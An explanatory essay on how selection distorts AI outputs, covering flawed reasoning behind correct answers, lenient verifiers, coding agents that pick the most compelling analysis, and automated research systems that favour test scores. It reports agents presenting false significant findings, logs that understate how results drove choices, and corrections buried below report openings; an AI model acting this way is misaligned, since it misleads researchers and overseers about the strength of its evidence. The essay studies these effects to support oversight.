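The worst figures come from a manual study of 455 olympiad problems by Mahdavi and colleagues, cited in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). When the final answer was right, the whole solution was correct 12.5% of the time for OpenAI's o1 and 14.3% for o3-mini, and never for three other models, including DeepSeek R1. These models are now old, and somewhat newer ones did much better in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), where human judges graded more than 5,000 model-written proofs. When a correct proof was required as well as a correct answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 8% below its final-answer accuracy, but o3 scored almost 30% below.

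Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, chose 32 questions that a small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always by unsound reasoning. The reasoning was also flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers to these questions, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because of how the researchers picked the questions, these are not general rates, but they show that stronger models can also reach right answers to such questions by unsound reasoning.

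Some of the flawed solutions divided by a quantity without checking that it wasn't zero, or tested a few cases and declared a rule for all of them. Another type reached the right value by an invalid method, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. The "miracle steps" of the title are sudden jumps to a correct expression that nothing before them supports. Mang and colleagues made the small model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. That fits the idea that the model sometimes recalls an answer and inserts it into a failed derivation, although the evidence is only a correlation.

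The problem occurs in medicine as well as mathematics. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, tested four open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on the Spanish exam for specialist medical training. The models gave a one-sentence clinical reason for accepting or rejecting each option. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, compared the reasons with physicians' published comments on 108 questions. Depending on the model, 13% to 38% of correct answers included an unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option. The grader also counted reasons as unsound if they were too vague, so not all of these are medical errors. The models were no less confident in these answers than in the others, so filtering by confidence would not have caught them.

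Newer models would probably do better on most of these tests. But the share of right answers that come with flawed reasoning depends on how hard the problem is for the model, and people tend to give stronger models harder problems.

### When a verifier reads the reasoning

One remedy is to have a verifier score the reasoning as well as the answer. Selection then depends partly on the trace, because a different argument for the same answer could get a different score. How much this helps depends on how well the verifier distinguishes sound traces from flawed ones. Suppose a share s of the traces are sound and a share f are flawed. If the verifier passes a share a of the sound traces and a share b of the flawed ones, then the share of kept traces that are flawed is fb / (sa + fb).

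Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on b in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They damaged the reasoning in correct solutions to mathematics problems but kept the answers. They did this by shuffling the steps, deleting an essential one, removing a premise from the question, or replacing the argument with a circular one. They then asked nine models to grade the results. Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, gave full marks to about 17% of the damaged solutions, GPT-5 to 48% and the older o1 to 75%. Each of the nine could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems.

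If a verifier passes 95% of sound traces and 17% of flawed ones (b = 17%), it would cut the flawed share on the hard problem above from 67% to 26%. With b at 48%, it would cut the share to 50%. These figures are only illustrations, since flaws that models produce naturally may be easier or harder to spot than planted ones.

In one problem, Jeff has twice as many toy cars as toy trucks and 60 vehicles in total, and the task is to find how many trucks he has. The damaged solution consists of an appeal to a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and an assertion that the number must be 20. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it didn't contain, though the solution does include the fact that 20 and its double make up the 60, which is a kind of check. The 195 people who took the same test were also close to chance at spotting deleted steps, so some of the models' errors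 may be leniency about what a solution has to spell out.

The final answer clearly influenced the grades. Sun and colleagues tested four open models by taking damaged solutions that each model had accepted and raising the final answer by one, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The verdict flipped in 51% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. A filter that grades this way can appear to score the reasoning while mostly checking the answer, even if a lenient human marker might behave similarly.

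A verifier's training can also depend on answer checks. Process reward models, which are verifiers that score each step of a solution, are trained on examples of good and bad steps. Human labels are expensive, so developers often estimate whether a step is good by how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from that step. According to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), verifiers trained on such estimates were significantly worse at locating faulty steps than one trained on a smaller set of human labels.

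Verifiers that read the reasoning can still help a lot. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, GPT-5 judged proofs with 90.8% accuracy, about as well as people did. Generating several proofs and selecting one with standard methods raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 36%, and ranking them against each other raised it to 47%. Because proofs often have no final answer to compare with a key, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes training a model to verify and improve its own proofs.

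During training, Mang and colleagues used a verifier, a small model that learned to score solutions from 0 to 10 against a marking scheme Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for each problem. Rewarding solutions for these scores instead of for correct answers cut miracle steps from 175 to 50. With 1,024 attempts at each problem of a 2024 competition, the share of problems with at least one correct and sound solution rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini also graded the results, which could have favoured the new method, but a comparison with human grades found no such bias. Still, 17.6% of the solutions that scored 10 were flawed.

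In some tasks, a verifier can check parts of a response but not the whole. A report on a medical image may name the right type of scan but include a finding that the image doesn't support. Zhang and colleagues have a judge check individual claims, each of which may count for some candidates and against others. The method then returns the winner with a log of the checks. It didn't help on every test, but the log is a better account of why the winner was selected than the candidate's own reasoning, because the logged checks affected the scores.

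### Selecting well or solving the problem

Sun and colleagues also found that models often graded a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. A verifier that does this may pick good solutions without gaining any information from the candidates. If so, a company that pays for eight attempts and a verifier might do as well by asking the verifier the question directly.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) introduces two controls that separate these possibilities. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered multiple-choice questions about long videos, producing eight candidate chains of thought per question, each ending in a letter. A verifier received frames from the video and the candidates' answers, then picked one. In the first control, the same verifier answered without the candidates, and the difference between its two accuracies measures what the candidates contributed. The second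 control is a stricter score that gives credit only for correct picks from the candidates' answers, because verifiers sometimes gave a letter that none of the eight candidates had proposed.

| Test | Verifier | Accuracy answering alone | Accuracy choosing among candidates | Accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-Holmes | Phi-3.5 | 32.5% | 51.8% | 58.9% |
| Video-Holmes | GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | 58.9% |
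| TempCompass | Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.3% | 87.2% | 79.2% |

Phi-3.5, a weak model, gained 19 points from seeing the candidates but still did worse than counting votes. Muse Spark beat the vote by eight points on TempCompass, but it was slightly more accurate without the candidates, so its lead came from solving the problem itself rather than from selecting well. GPT-5.6 Sol gained from the candidates and beat the vote, but under the stricter scoring its lead over the vote was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

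The controls help an overseer interpret a verifier's approval. The verifiers in this experiment worked from the candidates' answers, so their choice of a letter was not an endorsement of the accompanying chain of thought. A verifier that receives the full reasoning could behave the same way, and an overseer could not tell from its headline accuracy. Withholding the candidates takes one extra run per question. A similar test for the reasoning would keep the answers and swap or remove the arguments to see whether the verifier's choice changed.

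### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has a stricter filter. In a language such as Lean, an author writes a claim and its proof in formal notation, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. As Wang and colleagues note, formal proofs avoid the problem of right answers with flawed reasoning. The filter checks the argument itself, so f and the flawed share are both zero. A classifier that scores highest of 20 may have been lucky on the test emails, but a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many attempts failed before it.

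In Lean, the puzzle about Jeff's toys would become the claim that for whole numbers c and t, if c = 2t and c + t = 60, then t = 20. An appeal to the Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium would fail, because nobody has proved any such principle. An author who skips a step has to mark the gap with a placeholder, and Lean then warns that the proof is incomplete. So the circular solution that GPT-6 Astra gave full marks could not pass as a complete proof.

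Lean does not check whether the formal claim matches the original question. If a model swapped the cars and trucks and wrote t = 2c, it could give a valid proof that Jeff has 40 trucks. Someone still has to read the claim, though not necessarily the proof. Wang and colleagues describe translating ordinary mathematics into formal language as a significant challenge.

Lean also doesn't check any account of how the author found the proof. For the toy puzzle, the proof can be a single command, "omega", which calls a built-in procedure for this kind of arithmetic. The author can add a comment above it saying, for example, that the key insight was to think of the collection as three equal groups of 20. Lean ignores comments, so it would accept the file even if the comment were false. If a model made 500 attempts at a harder theorem and one passed, the model's description of the idea that led to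 the proof would need separate evidence, such as the record of the other 499 attempts.

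## A data-analysis agent that reports its most compelling finding

Unlike a formal proof, a p-value can mislead if many attempts came before it. The p-value, the usual measure of evidence in empirical research, is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. The calculation of a p-value assumes that the researcher chose the analysis without looking at the results.

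Coding agents, which are language models that can read files and write and run programs, often break this assumption. A researcher gives the agent a dataset and a question, and the agent inspects the data, tries several analyses, picks one and writes up its reasons. It acts as both generator and filter. Anyone can read the filter's rule in the email system, but an agent's rule exists only in its behaviour, and its written reasons may not describe that rule correctly.

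In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) measure the agent's rule for choosing an analysis by observing its behavior. They rerun the agent on altered versions of the data, count how often it picks the same analysis, and use the counts to correct the p-value.

### How choosing an analysis distorts its p-value

Suppose a minimum-wage increase had no effect on employment, and an agent tests for an effect among teenagers and, separately, among adults. Both tests are sound, so each has a 5% chance of giving a p-value of 0.05 or less. If the tests are independent and the agent reports the lower p-value, there is a 9.75% chance (1 − 0.95²) that it will be 0.05 or less.

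The agent's code and its description of the analysis can both be correct. The agent can also give a good reason for focusing on teenagers, such as the fact that many of them earn the minimum wage. But if adults had produced the lower p-value, the agent could have found a good reason for focusing on adults.

Stronger selection causes larger errors, and the winner's curse affects p-values as well as accuracy scores. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) considers scientists who measure many effects and test only those that come out more than one standard error from zero. When there is no real effect, about 16% of the tests they run are significant, instead of 5%. To get back to 5%, they would have to raise the cutoff from 1.96 standard errors to 2.41.

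### Remedies older than coding agents

Post-selection inference offers several remedies. The simplest is to fix the analysis in advance, which agents can also do. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes agents that re-examine 324 finance papers, with one agent settling the list of alternative analyses and their statistical tests before any agent estimates one. Another remedy is data splitting, in which the analyst explores one part of the data and tests the chosen analysis on the rest. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) points out that the analyst can choose the analysis in any way, as long as the choice is independent of the second part. Splitting leaves less data for both exploring and testing.

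Simultaneous inference instead makes every test strict enough to allow for all the analyses that the analyst could have chosen. Berk, Brown and colleagues developed a version for regression in *Valid post-selection inference* (2013). It is valid however the analyst picked the variables, even if the choice was informal and undocumented, but it is usually stricter than any particular way of choosing requires.

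Gunsilius and colleagues condition on selection. Fithian and colleagues sum up this approach as "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." Among the occasions when an analyst would choose a given test and there is no effect, the test should be wrong at most 5% of the time. The analyst cannot count the selection itself as evidence, but can use the other information in the data. Data splitting wastes some of that information, because the test ignores the part of the data used to choose it. Data carving recovers the information left in that part, as *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains.

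Conditioning on selection can be very simple when the selection rule is known. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) shows that if an analyst always reports the lowest of several independent p-values, the corrected value is the lowest divided by the second lowest. A p-value of 0.001 becomes 0.002 if the second lowest is 0.5, but 0.1 if the second lowest is 0.01, so the same result can be strong or weak evidence. But this method requires a known rule, and nobody can write down the rule that a coding agent follows.

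### Estimating the agent's rule by replay

Gunsilius and colleagues build on Sood's method by estimating the part of the rule that matters. Let u be the p-value that the agent reported. The corrected p-value is the probability, if there were no effect, of getting a p-value of u or lower *on datasets where the agent picks this analysis*. The original p-value is not restricted to those datasets.

The derivation has three steps:

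1. If there is no effect, the analysis gives a p-value of u or lower on a share u of datasets. Call the agent's rate of picking the analysis on these datasets a₁. Both things then happen on a share u·a₁ of all datasets.
2. On the remaining share, 1 − u, the p-value is higher than u. If the agent picks the analysis on these datasets at a rate a₀, they contribute (1 − u)·a₀.
3. The agent therefore picks the analysis on a share u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀ of all datasets. The corrected p-value is the fraction of these on which the p-value is u or lower:

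u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

Dividing this by u gives the selection multiplier, which is the ratio of the agent's chance of picking the analysis when its p-value is u or lower to its overall chance of picking it. If the results don't affect the agent's choice, a₁ equals a₀, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value stays the same. If the agent picks the analysis only when the p-value is u or lower, a₀ is zero and the corrected p-value is 1, so the result is no evidence.

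In the example of teenagers and adults, with u = 0.05, the agent reports the finding about teenagers 97.5% of the time when their p-value is 0.05 or less and 47.5% of the time otherwise. The formula gives 0.0975, which matches the direct calculation.

A real agent's rates have to come from experiments. Gunsilius and colleagues draw random subsamples of the original data and run the agent's final program on each one. They sort the subsamples by whether the analysis gives a p-value of u or lower. They then start fresh copies of the agent on subsamples from each group, with the original prompt. Each copy chooses an analysis and describes its statistical model and the hypothesis it tested. It sees the description of the original analysis only after that, and then judges whether the two match.

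The agent could react to anything unusual in its files, so the subsamples have to look like real datasets. The researchers avoid the bootstrap, a common method that draws observations with replacement, because it creates duplicates. They also update the sample sizes in the documentation, because agents in early trials noticed that these didn't match the data and spent time trying to reconcile them.

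### An immigration finding and the log behind it

In one application, Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries, along with immigration figures. They wrote the prompt as if it came from someone whose team works with groups that favour more open immigration. They asked whether people in countries with more immigrants support government welfare less, and told the agent to lead with the most compelling finding.

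The agent ran the same regression for six questions about what governments should provide. All six estimates were negative, meaning support was lower where there was more immigration. The agent chose to report the result for the question about a decent standard of living for the unemployed. When immigrants' share of the population was 10 percentage points higher, support was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale (p = 0.0123).

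The researchers then reran the agent on subsamples of 16 countries. It picked the same analysis on 79 of the 500 subsamples where that analysis gave a p-value of 0.0123 or lower, and on 32 of 500 where the p-value was higher. So a₁ is 0.158, a₀ is 0.064, and the corrected p-value is

(0.0123 × 0.158) / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) ≈ 0.03.

The multiplier is about 2.4. The 95% bounds, which account for the limited number of replays, are above 1 for the multiplier and below 0.05 for the corrected p-value. The finding is still significant, but the evidence for it is weaker than the agent reported.

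After its first regression, the agent described the other regressions in its log as a "breadth check" and added that the results had not led it to stop or change its model. That may have been accurate, because the agent had settled on the six questions at the start and did not search beyond them. But it later wrote that it chose the unemployment question because "it has the clearest negative estimate". An overseer who read only the first entry would think the results had played no part in the choice. The second entry accurately gives the reason for the choice, but an overseer can't determine from it how much to discount the p-value.

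The agent's choice of lead analysis did not depend much on the client's politics, so an overseer looking for bias toward those politics would have missed the actual problem. When the researchers reran the original prompt on the full data, the agent led with the same analysis in 13 of 20 runs, compared with 11 of 20 when the prompt came from a team that wanted less immigration.

Another experiment on these surveys shows why an overseer can't work out the correction from the finished analysis. The agent received a menu of 108 regressions and one of three rules for choosing among them. On the full data, all three rules led to the same regression, with p = 0.026. The researchers knew the rules, so they could compute the right correction by applying each rule to 20,000 subsamples.

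| Rule given to the agent | Same choice when p was 0.026 or lower | Same choice when p was higher | Corrected p-value from replays | Corrected p-value from the known rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a regression named in advance | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Report the most negative result | 32 of 199 | 23 of 200 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report the named regression if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 198 of 200 | 9 of 200 | 0.366 | 0.350 |

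The agent could have submitted the same code, estimate and explanation under each rule, but the evidence is fairly good under the first two rules and almost worthless under the third. Picking the most negative of 108 results weakened the evidence surprisingly little, probably because the regressions use the same surveys and their results are correlated.

### When there is no effect to find

To see how often agents report effects that don't exist, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment-support programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured at two dates, and the programme had no effect on any outcome. They asked GPT-6-Luna for "one compelling, defensible finding" and an explanation of the choice. One run's code failed, and the agent reported a significant result in 97 of the other 99.

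Each analysis was sound on its own. When the researchers ran the agent's programs on new datasets with no effect, the programs gave significant results between 4.1% and 5.9% of the time, about as often as they should. Someone checking the statistical method would have found little wrong, even though all 97 findings were false.

After the correction, 5 of the 99 results (5.1%) were still significant. The agent picked its original analysis again in 10.1% of replays where that analysis looked at least as favourable as before, and in 0.31% of the others. Where the researchers could estimate both rates, the median multiplier was 19, which would turn a reported p-value of 0.01 into 0.19.

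The 5.1% figure comes from only 99 datasets, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. In 19 cases no replay picked the original analysis, so the method gave no estimate and counted the result as not significant. Still, tests on data from three published studies, with the treatment reassigned at random or invented, gave similar results. The agent reported a significant finding in 97.1% of these 102 datasets, and the finding remained significant after correction in 5.9% of them.

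Other agents selected less strongly on the simulated trials, but still heavily. GPT-6.1-Sol reported a significant effect 88% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, and Claude Opus 5.5 54%.

The correction also misses some real effects. The researchers repeated the simulation with a programme that raised employment after a year.

| True effect on employment | Detected by a test named in advance | Detected by the agent's chosen analysis on new data | Detected after the replay correction |
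|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 percentage points | 78.8% | 67.9% | 49.5% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99.0% | 98.0% | 87.9% |

The agent's uncorrected p-value was significant every time, but this is weak evidence because it is also significant 98% of the time when there is no effect. The results in the third column appear to favor testing the agent's chosen analysis on a second dataset of the same size instead, if a researcher can collect one. Replay is more useful when no new data are available, as with a historical survey.

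### The minimum wage and fast-food jobs

In 1994 the economists David Card and Alan Krueger published a famous study of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. New Jersey had raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and they compared the change in employment there with the change in Pennsylvania, where the minimum wage had stayed the same. Gunsilius and colleagues gave the data to GPT-6-Luna and asked it to select the most statistically compelling finding among the analyses it could justify.

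The agent measured employment in full-time equivalents, excluding managers, and adjusted for restaurant chain. It estimated that the minimum-wage increase raised employment by 2.97 workers per restaurant, with p = 0.0252. Card and Krueger's closest estimate was 2.30, with p = 0.055. In the replays, the agent picked the same analysis on 12.6% of subsamples where that analysis looked at least as favourable as before, and on 7.2% of the others. This gives a multiplier of 1.72 and a corrected p-value of 0.0433. Allowing for the limited number of replays, the 95% upper bound on the corrected p-value is 0.052, so the result is not significant under this stricter test.

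The replays also showed which choices depended on the results. The researchers looked at how the agents chose among four measures of employment and whether they adjusted for chain. The agents chose each option at least twice as often when it gave the lowest p-value as when it didn't, and one option 12.6 times as often. Convention also mattered, since even when the measure that excludes managers did not give the lowest p-value, the agents used it 39% of the time. An agent could defend any of these options in its report. GPT-6.1-Sol reviewed the replay analyses and judged 98.5% of them methodologically sound.

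By contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 picked its original analysis on 90.2% of the favourable subsamples and 90.4% of the others in the same task, so its multiplier was 1.00 and its p-value stayed at 0.041. It wrote that it had deliberately not led with the strongest result, because it had looked at about 30 results and reporting the lowest p-value among them "would overstate the evidence". The replays support this account, and they are better evidence for it than its plausibility because they could have contradicted it.

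This doesn't make Sonnet's explanations reliable in general, given its 74% rate of false findings in the simulated trials. It named Card and Krueger in 18.7% of its runs, so familiarity with the study might have made it more careful. But the multiplier was still only 1.01 when the researchers disguised the data.

### Corrections that agents make themselves

Agents sometimes notice that they have run many tests and adjust for it. On the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and applied a Holm correction, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. The replay correction raised the original p-value to only 0.053.

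A Holm correction is valid if the list of tests is fixed before anyone sees the data, but the agent counted only the tests it ran, and it would have run different ones on other data. On subsamples, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and the replays led to 129 distinct analyses in all. A list of 26 tests is therefore too short to guarantee the error rate, although correcting for those 26 already makes the finding non-significant.

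Readers can also miss these corrections. In the simulated trials without effects, GPT-6-Luna corrected 58% of the significant findings it reported, while the other three agents corrected nearly all of theirs. But the corrected value appeared in the opening of only 7% to 25% of these reports, depending on the agent. Of Luna's openings, 85% included no concrete reason to doubt the finding, compared with 35% of Opus's and 31% of Sonnet's. An overseer who reads only the opening may approve a result that the agent discounts further down.

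### What the replay correction takes on trust

The prompt must not depend on the data. If a researcher looks at the first results and asks the agent to try something else, the researcher's choice becomes part of the selection, and nobody can replay that choice. The agent also has to return to the same analysis often enough to measure, which is unlikely with a request like "find me something interesting". A researcher who wants a usable correction has to narrow the question first.

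The hardest condition to check is stability, which requires the multiplier on subsamples to match the one for the full dataset, or at least not be too small. The agent doesn't have to pick the analysis equally often at both sizes, because only the relative rates matter. But a weak pattern that influences the agent's choice in the full data may disappear in a subsample, and the correction could then be too small even with more replays.

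The subsamples also have to be a small part of the data, because large ones share the features that led the agent to this analysis on the full dataset. In the immigration case, each subsample contained 16 of the 46 countries. Under Gunsilius and colleagues' formula for the worst-case distortion, the agent's selection rate on subsamples could be off by up to 35 percentage points, even if it would pick this analysis on half of all possible datasets. A real agent's error is probably much smaller, but the theory gives little assurance of that with so few countries.

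Finally, the agent has to report truthfully *what* it did. Its program must implement the analysis it describes, and it must correctly judge whether two descriptions match. The researchers call this assumption "Trust your agent", though in the restaurant case they had GPT-6.1-Sol check Luna's matches. If the agent overlooks the same fraction of true matches in both groups, the error is harmless because the fraction cancels out of the formula. But if it wrongly declares matches equally often in both groups, the two rates move closer together and the correction becomes too small.

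The method doesn't require the agent to report truthfully why it chose the analysis. The calculation for the immigration finding would be the same whether the agent logged the search as a breadth check, logged that it had picked the clearest result, or logged no reason. This is a considerable advantage because an overseer can check a description of an analysis against its code but has no similar record for checking a stated motive.

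The correction deals only with selection. A corrected p-value of 0.03 is evidence that the association isn't due to chance, but it doesn't show that immigration is the cause, because countries with more immigrants may differ from others in many ways that affect support for welfare.

### Comparing a finding with other possible analyses

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) proposes a different check, the m-value, which compares a result with what other defensible analyses of the same data would give. An ordinary p-value instead compares it with what the same analysis would give on other data. The m-value is twice the share of defensible analyses whose estimates are at least as extreme as the reported one in the same direction. If 2% of them give an estimate at or below the reported one, the m-value is 0.04.

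Miao and colleagues find the other analyses with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, they gave each agent a persona that was for immigration, against it, or neutral. Each agent ran 100 analyses over ten rounds, and the software logged all of them, including those the agent never reported. After a review for serious errors, 4,392 analyses remained. About 71% had negative estimates, and the middle 95% ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one.

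The logs contain an example of how reasons can follow beliefs. Two agents saw almost the same small negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent recorded them as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent objected that differences between countries probably distorted the estimates, and decided to compare each country with itself over time. The objection is sensible, but it applied equally to the other agent's estimates. Across all the analyses, this adjustment made a positive result less likely, so it was not an obvious way to get the answer the persona favoured.

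Reviewers had trouble spotting the influence of the personas. A separate model passed 86% of the reports across four research questions. For 78% of a sample of 40 analyses, most of the human experts who judged the analysis found no major error. Yet on immigration and welfare, agents with opposite personas tended to report opposite effects.

Miao and colleagues also applied the m-value to 897 analyses by 42 human research teams. If the teams had picked at random from the same range of analyses, 5% of their analyses would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Building the comparison set cost about $100, and the set can be reused for every result on the same question. The replay correction, by contrast, needed 1,000 agent runs for a single immigration finding.

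Gunsilius and colleagues object that the m-value depends on which analyses are included in the comparison. Adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could bring in more negative estimates and make an unusual result look ordinary, even though the result and the data stayed the same. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the m-value depends on the choice of agents, personas and prompts, but they found that a different model and software agreed on 93% of the cases with an m-value below 0.05.

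The personas may also stop working as models change. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in the original study, on a corrected version of the data. Of the 37 analyses that passed review, 22 were significant in the persona's direction. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none were. They computed an m-value of 0.23 for Luna's finding about support for the unemployed, using 811 analyses from runs with contrasting prompts. By that measure the finding was unremarkable, although the replays showed that the agent had selected it partly for its result.

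The two numbers are compatible because a result can be typical of the available analyses even if the agent picked it for its p-value. Conversely, an agent that always chose the same eccentric analysis would have a multiplier of 1, leaving its p-value unchanged, even if most other defensible analyses supported the opposite conclusion. An m-value could reveal that. The replays on the restaurant data show that Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not choose its analysis for its result, but they don't show whether other reasonable measures of employment would have led to the same conclusion.

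## Research systems that write a paper about their best-scoring experiment

An agent that analyzes a dataset writes up one finding. Other systems automate more of the research process. They run a series of experiments, choose a result and write a full scientific paper about it. Most of them study machine learning, where an experiment is a program that trains a model and measures its accuracy, so a system can run dozens of experiments without a laboratory. In these systems the rationale is the paper, which is much longer than the paragraph about candidate 13. Readers expect it to explain why someone tried the method, how they tested it and why it works.

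### From many experiments to one paper

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models play the members of a research team. A person supplies the idea, and agents with titles such as "PhD" and "Postdoc" read the literature and agree on a plan. A software module then writes a program for the experiment and improves it in steps. The module keeps a small collection of its top-scoring programs, and at each step it edits or rewrites one of them and runs the new version. A language model serves as the reward function, scoring each program from 0 to 1 based on the plan, the code and the output.

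After the experiments, the PhD and Postdoc agents discuss the results until they agree on an interpretation that could help make "a compelling academic paper". The PhD and Professor agents then write the paper, and models acting as conference reviewers score it. Based on the scores, the PhD agent decides whether to finish the project or return to the planning, the experiments or the interpretation.

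*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also comes up with its own ideas. The system arranges its experiments in a tree. Each node is one experiment, with a plan, a program, results and plots, and new nodes branch off from old ones to fix an error or improve a working version. The search has four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning it, carrying out the main research, and running ablations, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. After each stage, a language model picks the best node, and the next stage starts from there. The system also reruns the winning experiments with different random seeds and averages the results, which reduces the effect of a lucky training run. But if every rerun uses the same test data, a method that happens to suit that data can still score well.

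In the best-known trial of this system, people made further selections. The system generated about 40 ideas, and Yamada and colleagues picked three. They ran the whole process several times on each idea and submitted the best manuscript for each to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored high enough for acceptance, which made it the first fully AI-generated paper to pass peer review. Yamada and colleagues disclose these choices and say they wanted to know whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, not how often it would. But the workshop's reviewers did not know which submissions came from the system, so they could not take the selection into account.

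### Hypotheses that come after the results

In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named a common research practice HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". A researcher looks at the results, forms a hypothesis that fits them, and writes the paper as if the hypothesis had come first. Getting ideas from data is a normal part of science, but presenting them this way hides how well they are supported. A hypothesis that passed a test it could have failed has more support than one built to fit the outcome, and the reader can't tell which of the two the paper contains. The reader also can't tell how many other results the researcher passed over, so the p-value may overstate the evidence, as in the example of teenagers and adults.

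A pipeline can produce HARKing without any intent to mislead. Suppose Agent Laboratory tests whether a training method makes image classifiers more accurate. Most versions of the program show no gain, but version 12, which also shrinks the images, does well and gets the top score from the reward function. The PhD and Postdoc agents read its output and agree that the interesting finding is that the method helps with small images. The PhD and Professor agents then have to turn this interpretation into a paper. Papers in this field normally motivate a hypothesis in the introduction, before reporting any results, so it would be natural for the agents to write, "We hypothesize that the method is most useful for small images." Each agent has done its job, and no step requires them to compare the introduction with the original plan.

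The tree in The AI Scientist v2 can have a similar effect. When a node branches off from a successful one, a model writes the new plan after the parent's results are in but before the new node runs. A paper that presents the plan as a prediction would be accurate about the new node's experiment, but would leave out the earlier results that suggested the plan, and those results may come from the same data.

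The accepted workshop paper shows that this doesn't always happen. The system originally proposed that adding a certain penalty during training would help neural networks deal with new combinations of familiar parts. The experiments showed no significant improvement and sometimes harm, and the paper reported that. However, the workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", asked for negative results, and Yamada and colleagues chose the three ideas partly because they fit its theme, so the usual pressure to report a success was missing.

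### Reversing the test scores

Machine-learning researchers normally compare versions on validation data and use the test data only once, at the end. If a system uses test scores to choose what to report, the winner's test score will tend to be too high, like candidate 13's 76%.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined whether the reward functions of the two systems do this. They invented a task that no language model could have seen before. A classifier has to accept or reject sequences of colored shapes according to a hidden rule, such as requiring exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The systems carried out full research projects on this task. From the logs of each project, the researchers took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test performance.

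They then showed each system's reward function two versions of the five candidates. One version had the real scores. The other had the same training and validation scores but reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate on training and validation had the worst test score, and vice versa. With 20 projects and ten repetitions, there were 200 choices per condition for each system.

| Candidate's rank on training and validation | AI Scientist v2, real scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores | Agent Laboratory, real scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores |
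|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the worst candidate in one condition to choosing it about half the time in the other. A reward function that ignored test scores would have made about the same choices in both. Agent Laboratory's shift was smaller, and the candidate with the best training and validation scores remained its most common choice. This may be because Agent Laboratory scores each candidate separately, while The AI Scientist v2 evaluates all five together, which makes a difference in test scores easier to see.

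The reported p-values are below 10⁻¹⁰ for both systems, but they treat the 200 choices as independent when each project contributed ten of them. This overstates the evidence, but a few unusual projects are unlikely to explain such large shifts.

Neither a coding agent nor a reward function made from a language model has a written rule that someone could read to see how it chooses. Reversing the scores while keeping the other inputs the same tests whether the choice depends on them. A paper about the winner would probably describe the merits of its method whichever candidate won.

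The experiment doesn't measure how much the systems inflate their results in practice. In real projects the best candidate on validation is often also the best on the test, so a system that looks at the wrong score will often make the same choice. *Scientist World* (2026) gives some idea of what happens when the test data stay hidden. Its agents improved a score they could see, and the researchers then measured the result on data the agents never saw. The correlation between the two gains was 0.57 when agents improved a published method and 0.69 when they designed a new one. A gain on the visible score became a loss on the hidden data in 8% and 5% of runs respectively. A visible score is therefore a reasonable guide for a search. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) takes a similar position, that a system may use any useful signal to guide its search but should confirm a discovery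 only with evidence the search could not adapt to.

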